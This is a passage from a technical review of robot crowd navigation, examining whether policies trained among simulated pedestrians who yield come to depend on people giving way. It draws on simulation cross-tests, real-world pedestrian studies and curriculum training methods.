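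In the evenly mixed crowd, the reactive-trained policy collided in 17.60% of runs, a little under half of its 40.48% among people who all ignored it. If collisions keep falling in proportion to the number of non-reactive people, one such person in a crowd of twenty would add a little under 2 points to the collision rate and lower the success rate from about 99% to about 97%. That would roughly triple the number of collisions, but a developer could easily mistake the drop in success for noise or a slightly harder set of runs.

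The clearest evidence that the crowd itself causes the reliance comes from a policy that had first learned to do without people's help. This is the policy from the previous section to which Santjoko and colleagues added a small set of weights trained among reactive people. They tested it in both crowds, with the added weights at full strength and scaled down:

| Strength of the added weights | Success among reactive people | Success among non-reactive people |
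|---|---|---|
| 0 (original policy) | 100.00% | 97.20% |
| 0.2 | 99.92% | 93.84% |
| 0.6 | 99.68% | 83.12% |
| 1 | 99.20% | 73.12% |

The more strongly the robot used what it had learned among reactive people, the more often it hit people who didn't react. At full strength, its success rate fell by 24 points among non-reactive people and by less than one point among reactive people. A developer who watched only the reactive crowd during this extra training would have seen almost no change except that the robot arrived sooner.

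Santjoko and colleagues also ran the policies on a Clearpath Jackal, a small four-wheeled research robot, with a goal 5 m ahead. The three pedestrians in the measured runs were simulated, and two of them reacted to the robot. The reactive-trained policy reached the goal in 23 of 30 runs, while an adaptive policy that knew in advance who would react reached it in all 30. With only 30 runs, the 95% confidence interval for the reactive-trained policy's success rate is about 59% to 88%. The result agrees with those from simulated mixed crowds, but it doesn't show whether a physical robot does better or worse than a simulated one. In a separate demonstration with real people, whom the researchers had told either to yield or to keep walking, the reactive-trained policy took a direct route and ran into someone.

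### Planners that assume cooperation from the start

ORCA and BRNE have a similar weakness, though neither is trained. BRNE uses game theory, treating the robot and the people around it as players who each choose a path based on what the others are likely to do. Santjoko and colleagues attribute both planners' low scores among non-reactive people to the assumption that pedestrians will help avoid a collision.

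Among reactive people, the planners ORCA and BRNE collided in 0.72% and 2.40% of runs, and most of their failures were timeouts. Among non-reactive people, their collision rates rose to 29.20% and 76.00%, and the policy trained with reactive people fell between them at 40.48%. Trial and error among people who give way thus produced a policy that depends on cooperation about as much as planners whose equations assume it.

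ORCA succeeded slightly more often than the reactive-trained policy in every crowd that contained non-reactive people, but it was much slower. In most of the crowds, it took about 23 s to reach its goal, while the learned policy took about 11 s.

ORCA's scores also seem to depend on the layout. It did better among Santjoko and colleagues' twenty non-reactive people than among Chen and colleagues' five, perhaps because five people all crossing the middle of a circle at once are harder to get through than a larger crowd moving in all directions.

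Higher scores among reactive people alone don't prove that a policy relies on people giving way, because almost any robot does better when people also try to avoid it. Liu and colleagues' 2022 policy, trained among non-reactive people, scored 79.20% among non-reactive people and 94.24% among reactive ones. A policy shows reliance when it does poorly among non-reactive people but another policy of the same design, trained among them, does well. The GenSafeNav policy trained among reactive people meets this condition in both sets of tests.

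### Who walked into whom

Non-reactive pedestrians will walk into a robot that is standing still, so the collision rate in such a crowd may include accidents the robot could hardly have prevented.

Vaglio and colleagues separate *active* collisions from *passive* ones. In their simulator, a collision is active if the robot is moving faster than 0.1 m/s and the person it hits is within 1.5 m in a 90-degree sector ahead. Any other contact with a person is passive, such as when someone walks into a nearly stationary robot or hits it from the side. In training, the robot loses 50 points for an active collision and 3.5 for a passive one.

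Malmir, Rahmati and colleagues (2026, *TASC*) trained a service robot in simulation and recorded what happened just before each collision. Their social-force pedestrians steer around the robot when it is in view and within 2 m, but never slow down for it. With ten people in the room, the robot collided with someone in 17.4% of runs. In 78% of those collisions the person was closing in faster than the robot was, and in 38% the robot was moving at less than 0.2 m/s.

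Malmir and colleagues also tried making the robot halt whenever it was about to hit someone. When it halted half a second before a predicted collision, it avoided between 6% and 15% of its collisions, depending on the size of the crowd. When it halted two seconds before, the collision rate with ten people rose to 30.9%, because people walked into the stationary robot. They conclude that the collision rate they measured depends on both the policy and how weakly the simulated people yield.

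The same must be true to some degree of the cross-tests, and neither Yao and colleagues nor Santjoko and colleagues separate active collisions from passive ones. But the results of their non-reactive-trained policies limit how much this could matter. In the crowd where Yao and colleagues' reactive-trained policy collided in 49.52% of runs, their non-reactive-trained policy, with the same network and top speed, collided in 2.93%. Some of the people in those collisions may well have walked into the robot, but a robot that had learned to expect this nearly always avoided them.

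### How far the result extends

Santjoko and colleagues took their network, reward and training settings from Yao and colleagues. Their repetition therefore confirms the result for GenSafeNav, in more kinds of crowd and on a physical robot, but provides little evidence about other designs. Chen and colleagues' best network, for example, took about the same time to cross a reactive crowd as a non-reactive one, so it may have learned to rely on people less. Swapping its training and test crowds would show whether it did. Shen and colleagues tested a different design at high, medium and low levels of responsiveness (the probability that a simulated pedestrian takes the robot into account), but they trained their own policy across varied levels, so it could not learn that everyone yields.

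Every pedestrian in both cross-tests moves by ORCA, so a reactive one adjusts to the robot's exact position and velocity at every time step. Yao and colleagues also report results for social-force pedestrians, but only with policies trained among non-reactive pedestrians. Nobody in these studies tested a policy trained among reactive pedestrians with people who notice the robot late or yield only partly. The half-and-half crowds come closest, but each person in them either reacts fully or not at all at any given moment.

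## What goes wrong when simulated pedestrians never react?

In both cross-tests, the policy trained among simulated pedestrians who ignored the robot was safer. Most developers already train this way by hiding the robot from the simulated crowd, a practice that began before there was evidence for it. This keeps the robot from learning to push through crowds, but it also means the robot never trains with pedestrians who make room for it.

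### From a test of prediction to a training rule

In 2018, Chen and colleagues tested navigation methods with a robot that the simulated pedestrians could not see. When nobody reacts to the robot, it has to forecast everyone's path to avoid a collision, so the test isolates how well a network reasons about moving people. The pedestrians also walk the same paths whatever the robot does, which let Chen and colleagues compare several methods' routes through one scene. They called this setting a "clean testbed" and described a setting where people and robot affect each other as more realistic.

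Two years later, Liu and colleagues made simulated people ignore the robot during training, so that it wouldn't learn to force everyone to yield. They didn't test whether it would learn this from people who reacted, because people ignored the robot in all six of their experiments. Three experiments varied the robot's field of view and three varied the number of people. They listed the lack of reaction as a limitation of their work, because real pedestrians and robots affect each other.

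In 2022, Liu and colleagues used the larger simulator that has since become standard, and kept the rule that simulated people never react. They justified it in the same words as earlier work, but conceded at the end of the paper that this assumption "does not hold".

Later papers also hid the robot from the simulated pedestrians. Zhou and Garcke (2024) did so in *Learning Crowd Behaviors in Navigation with Attention-based Spatial-Temporal Graphs* to keep the robot from learning to head too directly for its goal and come too close to people. In 2025, Yao and colleagues called the setting common practice. *Diffusion Policies for Short-Horizon Planning in Robot Crowd Navigation* (2026) still uses it.

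Yao and colleagues ran their cross-test to check whether the rule was justified. The test made the comparison missing from the 2020 paper, and its results supported the worry, at least for their own network and ORCA pedestrians.

### The case for hiding the robot

Among non-reactive people, a robot that drives at someone without turning pays the collision penalty, so pushing through never becomes the better choice.

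The cross-tests showed that the resulting policy also stays safe when people do react. Yao and colleagues also argue that some real pedestrians won't notice a robot, for instance because they are looking at a phone, and that a robot that doesn't rely on people to step aside can cope both with them and with people who do.

Safety might not have carried over in this way, since a person who moves unexpectedly could step into the robot's new path, but ORCA makes this unlikely. An ORCA pedestrian takes the shortest way out of a collision. Once the robot has begun to turn to one side, the pedestrian's shortest way out is on the other, so the two rarely dodge into each other's path. The cross-tests show that a policy trained with non-reactive pedestrians is safe among people who react *well*. The next section discusses whether real pedestrians do.

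### Longer routes

The clearest cost is distance. Santjoko and colleagues measured the average path over successful runs for three policies, two based on Yao and colleagues' GenSafeNav and one from Liu and colleagues' 2022 paper:

| Policy | Path among reactive people | Path among non-reactive people |
|---|---|---|
| GenSafeNav, reactive-trained | 10.66 m | 11.58 m |
| Liu and colleagues (2022), non-reactive-trained | 11.83 m | 13.53 m |
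| GenSafeNav, non-reactive-trained | 16.19 m | 16.52 m |

Among reactive people, the GenSafeNav policy trained with non-reactive people travelled 52% further than the one trained with reactive people. It covered 16.19 m in 16.24 s with a top speed of 1 m/s, so it hardly ever slowed down or waited, and drove around people instead. In one mixed-crowd run that Santjoko and colleagues plot, it goes around the entire crowd.

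It also made almost no use of the space that reactive people gave it. Its path was only 0.33 m shorter among them than among people who ignored it.

Training among non-reactive people doesn't explain all of this. Liu and colleagues also trained a policy among non-reactive people, but without GenSafeNav's safety limit on intrusions. Among reactive people, its path was only 1.17 m longer than that of the policy trained with reactive people, though it also collided in 5.44% of those runs. Yao and colleagues tested the limit's effect more directly by loosening it from 0.4 to 1.2, which shortened the average path of their non-reactive-trained policy from 25.24 m to 19.45 m.

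The limit alone doesn't cause the detour either, because the reactive-trained GenSafeNav policy had the same limit and took the short route. Most of the extra distance seems to come from combining the limit with non-reactive training. If people never step aside, the robot has to create all the clearance itself, so it goes further around them. The designs differ in other ways, so this attribution is only approximate.

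Santjoko and colleagues' added weights shorten the robot's route but make it less safe. At a fifth of full strength, they cut its path in a reactive crowd to 14.28 m and lowered success among non-reactive people by 3.4 points. At full strength, they cut the path to 10.87 m but lowered success by 24 points. A developer can therefore recover some of the lost distance with a small drop in success, but recovering most of it requires a much larger drop.

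Detours also require open space, and the standard simulator has no walls around its 12 m square. *Diffusion Policies for Short-Horizon Planning in Robot Crowd Navigation* reports that robots use the space outside it. Liu and colleagues' 2022 policy left the square in 16.1% of its successful runs, and a robot steered by ORCA did so in 31.8%. When the researchers added walls, counted touching them as a collision and retrained the policy, its success rate was about 74.5%, compared with the 87.0% reported for the open version.

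Some of that drop may come from robots hitting walls, but it still suggests that success rates in the open square overstate how well these policies get through a crowd. A robot in a corridor or a lift lobby can't leave the area to avoid people. Santjoko and colleagues' simulator belongs to the same family, and if it is also open at the edges, some of the 16 m routes may run outside the square too.

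### When there is no way around

Robotics researchers met this difficulty before they began training navigation policies by trial and error. Trautman and Krause (2010) named it the *freezing robot problem* in *Unfreezing the robot*. In a complex enough crowd, a planner classifies every path forward as unsafe, and the robot stops or makes needless evasive movements, although a workable path usually exists.

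One explanation is that a planner that predicts each person's movement separately has to allow for a wider range of positions the further ahead it looks. In a dense crowd, these ranges merge until they cover the whole floor. *Getting Robots Unfrozen and Unlost in Dense Pedestrian Crowds* (2018) calls this an uncertainty explosion.

Trautman and Krause argued that planners freeze in crowds for reasons that have little to do with prediction or its uncertainty, so better prediction alone is unlikely to help. For example, suppose people with a radius of 0.3 m stand in a square grid, one per square metre. Neighbours' centres are 1 m apart, which leaves 0.4 m between their bodies, and a robot with the same radius is 0.6 m wide. The robot doesn't fit, even if it knows exactly where everyone will be. If the two people beside a gap each move 10 cm away from it, the robot just fits. The planner freezes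 because its forecast doesn't account for people moving to make room for the robot.

Liu and colleagues found similar evidence in 2022 when they gave one version of their robot the true positions of nearby people for the next five time steps instead of a neural network's forecasts. In the main simulator, the success rate rose only from 89.0% to 90.0%. In a simpler one, where people kept their goals and all had the same size and top speed, it stayed at 94.0%. But five steps is only about 1.25 seconds, so knowing people's positions further ahead might have helped more.

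In 2013, Trautman, Ma and colleagues tested the argument on a real robot in *Robot Navigation in Dense Human Crowds*. Over about three months they recorded 488 runs in which the robot had to cross 6 m of a university cafeteria among lunchtime customers. Their planner assigns probabilities to the possible future paths of each person and the robot, then multiplies them by a factor that shrinks whenever two paths come close together at the same moment. In the most probable combination of paths, everyone gives way a little, and the robot follows its own path from that combination.

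At about one person per square metre, the version of this planner that allowed for several possible destinations performed about as well as a human driving the robot by remote control. A planner with no model of cooperation behaved unsafely more than three times as often. An operator stayed within a few metres of the robot and probably influenced the crowd, but this was true for all the planners.

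This result seems to contradict the cross-tests, where the robot that didn't expect people to make way was the safest. Density may explain much of the difference, since the cafeteria at its busiest was about seven times as dense as the simulated crowds. On an even grid, the simulated people would stand about 2.7 m apart, and a robot could pass between them without anyone moving. The cafeteria tests also differed in using real people and planners that had not learned from millions of trial runs.

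Trained policies don't usually freeze in these simulators. Yao and colleagues' policy, trained with non-reactive pedestrians, ran out of time in only 0.13% of runs. In 2020, Liu and colleagues tested their robot among 20 people, some of them standing in groups. Its successful runs took 15.52 s on average, compared with 19.66 s for ORCA, which timed out more often as they added people. A trained robot gets no reward for standing still, so it takes the least bad route. But Trautman and Krause's definition of freezing includes needless evasive movements, which the 16 m detours resemble.

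In a tighter space, a non-reactive-trained policy has no learned way of getting people to make room. Let r be the robot's state, h the state of the people around it and a the robot's action. When nobody reacts, the probability of the next state splits into two factors:

P(r′, h′ | r, h, a) = P(r′ | r, a) × P(h′ | h)

The second factor doesn't depend on the robot or its action, so people follow the same paths whether the robot edges towards a gap, waits or turns away. In a reactive crowd that factor is P(h′ | h, r), so the robot's movement at one step can change where people go at the next. Edging forward may then open a gap, and training can reward it. In a non-reactive crowd, edging forward never opens a gap, so the policy can't learn to negotiate, however long it trains.

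Training with pedestrians who never react gives a policy no incentive to make people clear the way. The policy can still benefit if people happen to do so, because it responds to their current positions. This may be why Liu and colleagues' 2022 policy took a path 1.7 m shorter among reactive people than among non-reactive ones.

### Cutting close to people who keep walking

Making the robot invisible to simulated pedestrians prevents it from exploiting people who yield, but it may allow a different shortcut, because people who never react are unusually predictable. Liu and colleagues note that ORCA pedestrians tend to walk in straight lines when no one else is near, and a forecast that extended each person's current velocity worked almost as well for their robot as the neural predictor. A policy could learn to move through gaps that stay open only if everyone keeps walking.

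Suppose a robot and a person, each with a radius of 0.3 m, cross at right angles at 1 m/s, and the robot reaches the crossing point one second after the person. Their centres come within 0.71 m of each other, which leaves 11 cm between their bodies. If the person hesitates, or politely slows down for the robot, and is 20 cm further back than expected, the two collide unless the robot notices and corrects in time. The same holds when the robot goes first and the person is 20 cm further ahead than expected.

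The evidence that trained policies exploit non-reactive pedestrians is suggestive at best. Chen and colleagues plot the routes of four learned methods through one scene in which nobody reacts. CADRL, which considers one person at a time, passes the people in the middle aggressively. LSTM-RL slows sharply between the fourth and eighth seconds to avoid them. SARL hesitates and then takes a shortcut through the centre, while LM-SARL heads for the same opening from the start. Chen and colleagues say that the shortcut let these two robots keep some distance from others, so a direct route through non-reactive people isn't necessarily reckless.

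In a second scene, two people are about to cross the robot's straight path to its goal. CADRL and LSTM-RL give a high score to continuing at high speed. SARL slows down to wait, and LM-SARL turns to pass behind both people. Only the weaker methods seemed likely to cut in front of people, and these are single scenes picked as illustrations.

Liu and colleagues' 2022 measurements cover many more runs. They recorded how often the robot stood where someone would be within the next five steps, which is roughly how often it cut in front of people. Their 2020 network did so 23.91% of the time. The 2022 robot did so 16.13% of the time without forecasts of where people would go, and 4.18% with forecasts and an added penalty for standing where someone was forecast to be. The penalty is 10 points if the person is forecast to be there at the next step, and it halves with each further step.

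These figures show that training among non-reactive people doesn't by itself make a robot keep out of their way. They don't prove that the robots had learned to exploit fixed paths, because ORCA, which learns nothing, scored 19.61% in the same test, and the measure also counts moments when somebody walks up to the robot. Zhou and Garcke's results support the first conclusion. In their crowd of 15 people who ignored the robot, an earlier method, Relational Graph Learning, came uncomfortably close to people more than six times as often as their own network did.

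Keeping the robot clear of people's paths tends to lengthen its route. Liu and colleagues attribute their robot's longer paths to a penalty that discourages short but impolite ones. When Yao and colleagues loosened their safety limit, the robot's path became shorter, but the share of time it spent on ground that people were about to cross rose from 2.73% to 7.31%. The simulated people in these experiments never stopped short or sped up when the robot cut close, so it is unknown how often such a pass would end in a collision.

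## Do real people give way to robots?

Observations of real people mostly support using simulators with reactive pedestrians. People who notice a robot usually get out of its way, sometimes more readily than they would for another person. But some don't notice it in time, and a few walk up to it. The evidence is thin because none of the studies below measures how often a passer-by on a collision course with a robot moves aside when the robot does nothing to avoid the collision, which is the most important number for building a simulator.

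### Walkers and a robot that never turns

The closest thing to that number comes from an experiment in a gymnasium. In *How do walkers avoid a mobile robot crossing their way?*, Vassallo, Olivier and colleagues (2016) asked seven volunteers (six men and one woman, average age 26) to walk at their normal pace through a gap between two-metre-high walls. Beyond the gap, a robot 1.42 m tall and weighing 25 kg crossed their path in a straight line at 1.4 m/s, about walking speed, whatever the person did. The researchers measured each person's speed on the way in and timed the robot to reach the crossing point within 0.6 seconds of them. They had told the volunteers that a moving obstacle might get in their way.

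At each moment, they calculated which of the two would pass first if both kept their speed and direction, and by what distance. Comparing the start of the encounter with the crossing itself shows when the person changed the order:

| On course at the start to pass | Actually passed | Trials |
|---|---|---|
| First | First | 104 (43%) |
| First | Second | 70 (29%) |
| Second | Second | 69 (28%) |
| Second | First | 0 |

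People passed behind the robot in 139 of the 243 trials (57%), but in half of those they were already on course to do so. In the 174 trials where they were on course to pass first, they gave up that lead 70 times (40%). They never took the lead from the robot. They tended to give up the lead when it was small. The median predicted gap at the start was about 0.3 m in the trials where they gave up the lead and about 0.8 m in the closer trials where they kept it.

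Letting the robot go first took more adjustment than staying ahead, so convenience doesn't explain why people gave way. Vassallo and colleagues suggest that the volunteers did so because they couldn't tell how the robot was controlled or where it was going, because they had little experience with such machines, and because it looked heavy enough to hurt their legs.

Nobody collided with the robot, and the closest approach averaged 0.83 m. The robot did not avoid anyone, so the volunteers did all the avoiding, much like the simulator's always-yielding pedestrians. This was easy for them because they walked alone, expected an obstacle and had nothing else to attend to. With only seven people, each contributing about 35 trials, the 40% could easily be different in another group.

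Experimenters' instructions can also influence whether people give way. Jafari, Tsai and Liu (2026), in *Empirical Pedestrian Safety Assessment in a Mobile Robot*, had ten male volunteers, aged 23 on average, walk head-on towards a robot in a corridor 3.2 m wide, 200 times in all. The robot had a desired speed of up to 2 m/s and steered by variants of the social force model. The researchers wanted both sides to do some avoiding, so they told the volunteers to react to the robot as they would to a bicycle on a pavement. The trials are a fair test of the robot's steering but can't show whether people would have made way unprompted.

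### Passers-by who had not volunteered

The *PeRoI* dataset (Agrawal, Ostermann-Myrau and colleagues, 2025) avoids this problem because the researchers did not recruit participants. They filmed two outdoor sites, a university plaza and a pathway between office buildings, from above for two weeks. Most of the people were students and staff, and most were young. The researchers recorded 15,461 walking paths with no robot present, 2,948 with a parked robot and 260 with a moving one.

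The parked robots were a Toyota HSR (a wheeled robot with an arm), a Neobotix MPO700 (an industrial platform on wheels) and a Unitree Go1 (a robot dog about 40 cm tall). For the moving condition, an operator steered the robot dog along a fixed route. The researchers labelled each path by hand as avoidance (the person deviates to keep away from the robot), attraction (the person approaches or turns towards it) or neutrality (almost no change).

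| Robot | Avoidance | Attraction | Neutrality | Average distance kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toyota HSR, parked | 27.2% | 4.4% | 68.4% | 3.05 m |
| MPO700, parked | 34.0% | 1.6% | 64.5% | 3.26 m |
| Go1, parked | 26.4% | 7.8% | 65.8% | 3.24 m |
| Go1, moving | 26.1% | 8.0% | 65.9% | 3.41 m |

Many of the two thirds of people labelled neutral had no reason to change course, because the plaza measures 50 by 60 m and people passed more than 3 m from the robot on average. The label covers both someone whose path misses the robot by four metres and someone who walks straight at it while looking at a phone. The share of people who avoided the robot therefore probably understates how many would have done so if they had needed to. Santjoko and colleagues use the avoidance and neutrality labels as stand-ins for reactive and non-reactive people, so their work has the same ambiguity.

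The attraction figures may also be too low, because the researchers discarded the paths of people who lingered or circled. The result for the moving robot, which matters most for navigation, comes from 260 paths past a single robot. With that sample size, the 26% has a margin of error of five or six percentage points.

Agrawal and colleagues also used the recordings to test models of how people walk. On PeRoI, adding a force that pushes everyone away from the robot reduced the social force model's average error only from 1.118 m to 1.117 m. On JRDB, a dataset recorded from a robot moving close to people, the same force cut the error from 0.41 m to 0.34 m. A robot seems to alter mainly the paths of people near it. The best model in both tests used neural networks to learn the forces from data and accounted for people walking together where the recordings identified groups. Its error on PeRoI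 was 0.744 m.

### Robots on pavements and in an airport

For *Hello, I'm Delivering. Let Me Pass By*, Cheon and Shin (2026) followed delivery robots on foot for a week in each of two Seoul districts, among people who were busy with something else. The robots were about 72 cm tall, which the researchers describe as roughly knee-high, and moved more slowly than the delivery robots common on American campuses. They had been operating for more than a year, so many of the people they met were used to them.

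People consistently gave way, sometimes after the robot prompted them, and the robots rarely moved to avoid anyone. When a person blocked its path, a robot sounded a car horn or played a recorded voice politely asking to pass. It made no sound for a dog, a parcel on the pavement or another delivery robot.

Pedestrians behaved differently in the two districts, though. In the first, a part of central Seoul that draws about 650,000 commuters and visitors a day, people walked fast, often while on the phone, and very few looked down. Near-collisions and last-moment sidesteps were frequent. In the second, a newer district on the outskirts, people strolled in small groups and often stopped to watch the robot go by. Cheon and Shin don't count encounters, so "consistently" can't be turned into a probability. A company employee was also monitoring the robots in the central district from a distance.

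Other field studies describe the same pattern. Marohn (2025), in *Navigating Shared Space*, recorded 25 observations of pedestrians meeting delivery robots in West Hollywood, looking at whether they veered, stopped or changed speed. That is enough to illustrate the kinds of response, but too few to reliably estimate how common each one is. Brown, Pelikan and Broth (2026), in *Walking with Robots*, review studies of delivery robots in Europe, the United States and South Korea and repeatedly find that bystanders clear space for the robot and adapt to its movement. In Tallinn, passers-by even freed robots stuck in snow.

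Their own material is six hours of video of two kinds of floor-cleaning robot at a large European airport, where most travellers meet the machine once and know nothing about it. The recordings show a problem that the simulators leave out. A robot stops abruptly, the person in front of it stops too, and neither moves because the person can't tell whether the robot is waiting or about to go. Jafari and colleagues saw something similar when two of their steering methods brought the robot almost to a halt just before it reached the person. Some volunteers took this for hesitation and felt less comfortable. An ORCA pedestrian responds only to positions, velocities and sizes, so it doesn't interpret a stop as a sign of intention.

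### What changes the answer

Attention and haste seem to matter most, judging by the difference between the two Seoul districts. Both can also change within a day. During the lunch hour, the robots often stopped and honked on crowded pavements, but they moved smoothly outside peak hours. Office workers heading out to eat complained that the robot was in the way, and some of those coming back patted it.

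People can't give way to a robot they haven't seen, and a small robot is easy to miss in a crowd. Before their cafeteria experiments, Trautman and colleagues tried a low robot with a laptop on its back and a camera on a pole at about 90 cm, and found it nearly invisible to customers once there were more than 0.3 people per square metre. One person said it disappeared into the crowd because it lacked the volume of a human body (Trautman 2013, *Robot Navigation in Dense Crowds*). The team then built it up to the size of a human torso, with extra camera arms, a tablet for a face at about 1.2 m and a sun hat. They also kept it moving constantly, since a stationary robot is easier to miss. The cafeteria results therefore apply to a robot designed to be noticed.

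Appearance affects what people do once they have seen the robot. In PeRoI, people avoided the industrial platform more often than the robot dog and were more often drawn to the dog. Vassallo and colleagues' volunteers gave up their lead to a robot that was tall and looked heavy. None of these comparisons varies size alone, so they don't separate the effect of size from that of shape or novelty.

How age and culture affect whether people give way is mostly unknown. The controlled experiments used volunteers in their twenties, and PeRoI covers mainly students and university staff. Older people and wheelchair users may be less able to step aside quickly, and Cheon and Shin note that an earlier study of delivery robots on city pavements reported obstruction and accessibility problems. Brown and colleagues cite evidence that the distance people like to keep from an approaching robot varies with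 culture and personality. None of these studies tested the same robot in two countries, so the agreement between results from Seoul, Europe and the United States is encouraging but doesn't come from a controlled comparison.

If people defer to a robot partly because they don't know what it will do, as Vassallo and colleagues suggest, they may defer less as they become familiar with it. The Seoul observations suggest that a year of exposure doesn't end the deference, at least when the robot has a horn, but people there did lose some of their reserve. Pedestrians fiddled with the robots' antennas, and some opened the food compartments of parked ones. In the Caltech cafeteria, one customer worked out that the robot was looking for a clear path and kept stepping in front of it as it turned.

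Students on some American campuses have had much longer to adapt. *Observed sidewalk autonomous delivery robot interactions* dates the first commercial services there to early 2019. A study that observed the same street from a robot's first week onwards could settle whether people give way less as they get used to robots, but none of the work described here does this.

### Do people treat a robot like another person?

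Simulated pedestrians usually give way to robots, because both ORCA and the social force model began as rules for agents avoiding others of their own kind. Some evidence suggests that real people do too. Vassallo and colleagues studied people crossing paths with a robot and compared the results with an earlier experiment in which two people crossed paths under similar conditions. In both, walkers judged the risk of collision accurately, changed course only when they needed to and finished adjusting well before the crossing. They also kept almost the same distance, 0.81 m from another person and 0.83 m from the robot.

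When two people cross paths, both adjust, and the one who passes second adjusts more. The order is usually settled early, and an observer can predict it with 95% confidence when the two are still 2.5 m from crossing. With the robot, people reversed the initial order in 29% of trials. A model fitted only to pairs of people would therefore mispredict who goes first in many encounters with a robot, and would tend to underestimate how much the person defers.

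ORCA's even split doesn't match either case exactly. Trautman and colleagues tried using reciprocal velocity obstacles, the forerunner of ORCA, to steer their cafeteria robot. They gave up because, with noisy measurements of people's positions, the robot behaved erratically and sometimes failed to respond to a single person walking straight at it. They also objected that the method assumes everyone chooses velocities by a fixed rule, which real people don't.

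Recordings of crowds contain little evidence of how people respond to robots. Among the datasets that Agrawal and colleagues compare, ETH contains 750 pedestrian paths and no robot, and JRDB contains 1,786 paths, of which only 28 show a response to the robot. For his thesis, Trautman ran ten tests on the ETH footage, giving his planner the same start and goal as a real pedestrian walking through a dense crowd. The planner predicted that gaps would open and took nearly the same route as the pedestrian, while a planner that expected no cooperation went around the crowd. But the gaps had opened for a person, so the tests couldn't show that they would open for a robot, which is why he went on to run tests in a cafeteria.

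Daulatabad and Nath (2024), in *Learning Strategies for Successful Crowd Navigation*, raise a general objection to human data. People coordinate through eye contact, facial expressions, gestures and speech, most of which overhead cameras don't capture and a robot couldn't return. They conclude that a robot should learn from encounters between people and a real robot, which they recorded by steering one through a university hallway with a joystick. Their objection is strongest for close, negotiated encounters. For brief crossings in open space, the matching distances suggest that human data is a reasonable first approximation.

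### Should a robot count on people to make room?

Trautman and colleagues argue that in a dense crowd it has to, because otherwise it runs into the freezing robot problem. Their cafeteria experiment supports this with three planners that differ in what they expect of people:

| Planner | Runs | Unsafe runs |
|---|---|---|
| Expects no cooperation | 126 | 63% |
| Expects cooperation, one destination per person | 89 | 28% |
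| Expects cooperation, several possible destinations per person | 108 | 19% |

A run counted as unsafe if the robot came within a metre of someone, neither was making progress towards avoiding the other, and the operator had to stop the robot. The planner that expected no cooperation tried to creep along the walls, where the robot couldn't steer precisely enough. The other two drove into the crowd, and people made room. Human operators steering by remote control did better than any planner. Trautman and colleagues first reported that their best planner was comparable with these operators up to about one person per square metre, but lowered that figure to nearly 0.8 in the 2015 journal version.

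The experiment scored the robot's runs but didn't count how many people gave way, so their cooperation is an inference, though a plausible one. Signs at the doors had also warned customers about the robot. Still, the experiment shows that refusing to rely on people isn't automatically the safe choice, at least in a small space with walls.

On the opposing view, even if most people cooperate, a robot meets many people, and the ones who don't cooperate determine whether it hurts someone. Suppose that on each trip a robot has 20 encounters in which it will hit the other person unless they move. If one person in 50 fails to move, the chance of at least one collision on the trip is 1 − 0.98²⁰, or about 33%. If only one in 200 fails to, it is still about 10%. The hurried commuters on their phones in central Seoul suggest that inattentive people aren't rare. Santjoko and colleagues make a similar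 point about a robot that tries to judge whether each person will yield. If it wrongly decides that someone will, it relies on cooperation that never comes.

The two sides partly mean different kinds of reliance on people giving way. The cafeteria planner aimed for gaps that it predicted people would open, but when a collision was imminent it stopped moving forward, turned on the spot and searched for another path. Even with this fallback, the operator had to intervene in about a fifth of the runs. The reactive-trained policies in the cross-tests had no separate fallback.

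How much a robot can acceptably rely on people giving way also depends on its speed. The simplest planner in the cafeteria drove the robot at no more than 0.3 m/s. At that speed, it could stop in half a second, covering about 8 cm under constant braking. With the same brakes, a robot moving at 1 m/s, the top speed in Santjoko and colleagues' simulations, would need 1.7 seconds and 83 cm. In that time, a person walking towards it at 1.3 m/s without looking up would cover more than two metres.

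## Does training on varied or recorded pedestrians remove the reliance?

Most real people make way for a robot, but some don't. Developers can prepare a robot for this by varying how simulated people respond to it, or by replacing them with recordings of real people. Both approaches remove most of the reliance on people giving way. However, training on varied responses tends to produce a compromise between safety and short routes, and recorded people may help mainly because they never react to the robot.

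### Taking the help away during training

Shen and colleagues trained their H2INT policy among ORCA pedestrians who differ in how readily they respond. At the start of each episode, the simulator draws each person's responsiveness at random from a range around the crowd's mean. This value is the probability that the person reacts at each time step when the robot is in view and within sensing range.

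If each person's reaction were redrawn at random at every step, people would flicker between reacting to the robot and ignoring it. A filter prevents this by changing a person's state only after several draws in a row favour the change, but it also exaggerates the differences between people. Shen and colleagues don't give the number of draws required. If it were three, a person with a responsiveness of 0.3 would react only about 11% of the time the robot was in view, and a person with 0.7 about 89%.

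The policy gets no direct signal of which pedestrians are reacting to the robot. It observes the robot's own state and the relative positions of nearby people, but not their velocities. Its memory carries information between steps, so it can infer how people are moving and, in principle, whether they are making room.

Training starts with a mean pedestrian responsiveness of 0.8. Each time the robot's success rate stays above a threshold, the training program lowers the mean by a fixed amount, until it reaches zero. The robot therefore learns to reach its goal with the pedestrians' help before that help is gradually removed.

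Shen and colleagues tested the finished policy and six others among 20 people at four levels of mean responsiveness, with 500 runs for each combination. The table gives success rates:

| Method | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H2INT | 99% | 97% | 94% | 95% |
| ORCA | 97% | 91% | 78% | 69% |
| Liu and colleagues (2022) | 92% | 86% | 82% | 89% |
| Liu and colleagues (2020) | 91% | 81% | 72% | 81% |
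| SARL | 88% | 79% | 73% | 53% |
| CADRL | 84% | 71% | 65% | 61% |
| Social force | 65% | 46% | 31% | 27% |

H2INT lost 5 points between 0.7 and 0.3, while the others lost between 10 and 34. It also did well in three layouts that were new to it, with 30 people walking in crossing streams, in opposing streams or at random. At the three levels above zero, it succeeded there in 99%, 93% and 91% of runs.

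### What the other methods' losses can't show

Shen and colleagues don't fully explain how they trained the other learned policies, so their results don't establish that those policies came to rely on people giving way or that varied training prevented this in H2INT. They state that every policy trained in the circle-crossing layout, but not how responsive the people were. The other policies' larger losses could reflect reliance if those policies trained only among reactive people, but reflect weaker networks if they went through the same declining schedule as H2INT.

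ORCA, which doesn't learn, lost 19 points between 0.7 and 0.3, as much as CADRL and Liu and colleagues' 2020 network. A loss of that size can therefore arise just because fewer people are helping. Liu and colleagues' 2022 network did 7 points better, or about three standard errors, when nobody reacted than when a few people did. A policy that relied on cooperation should do worse when nobody reacts. The result fits a network that trained among people who ignored the robot, as this one did in the original paper, and that predicts people less well when they switch between reacting and not reacting.

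The 2020 network shows a similar rise, but its results at 0.5 and at 0 are identical in all six measures, including navigation time to a hundredth of a second. One of the two rows is probably a copying error, so the rise isn't usable evidence.

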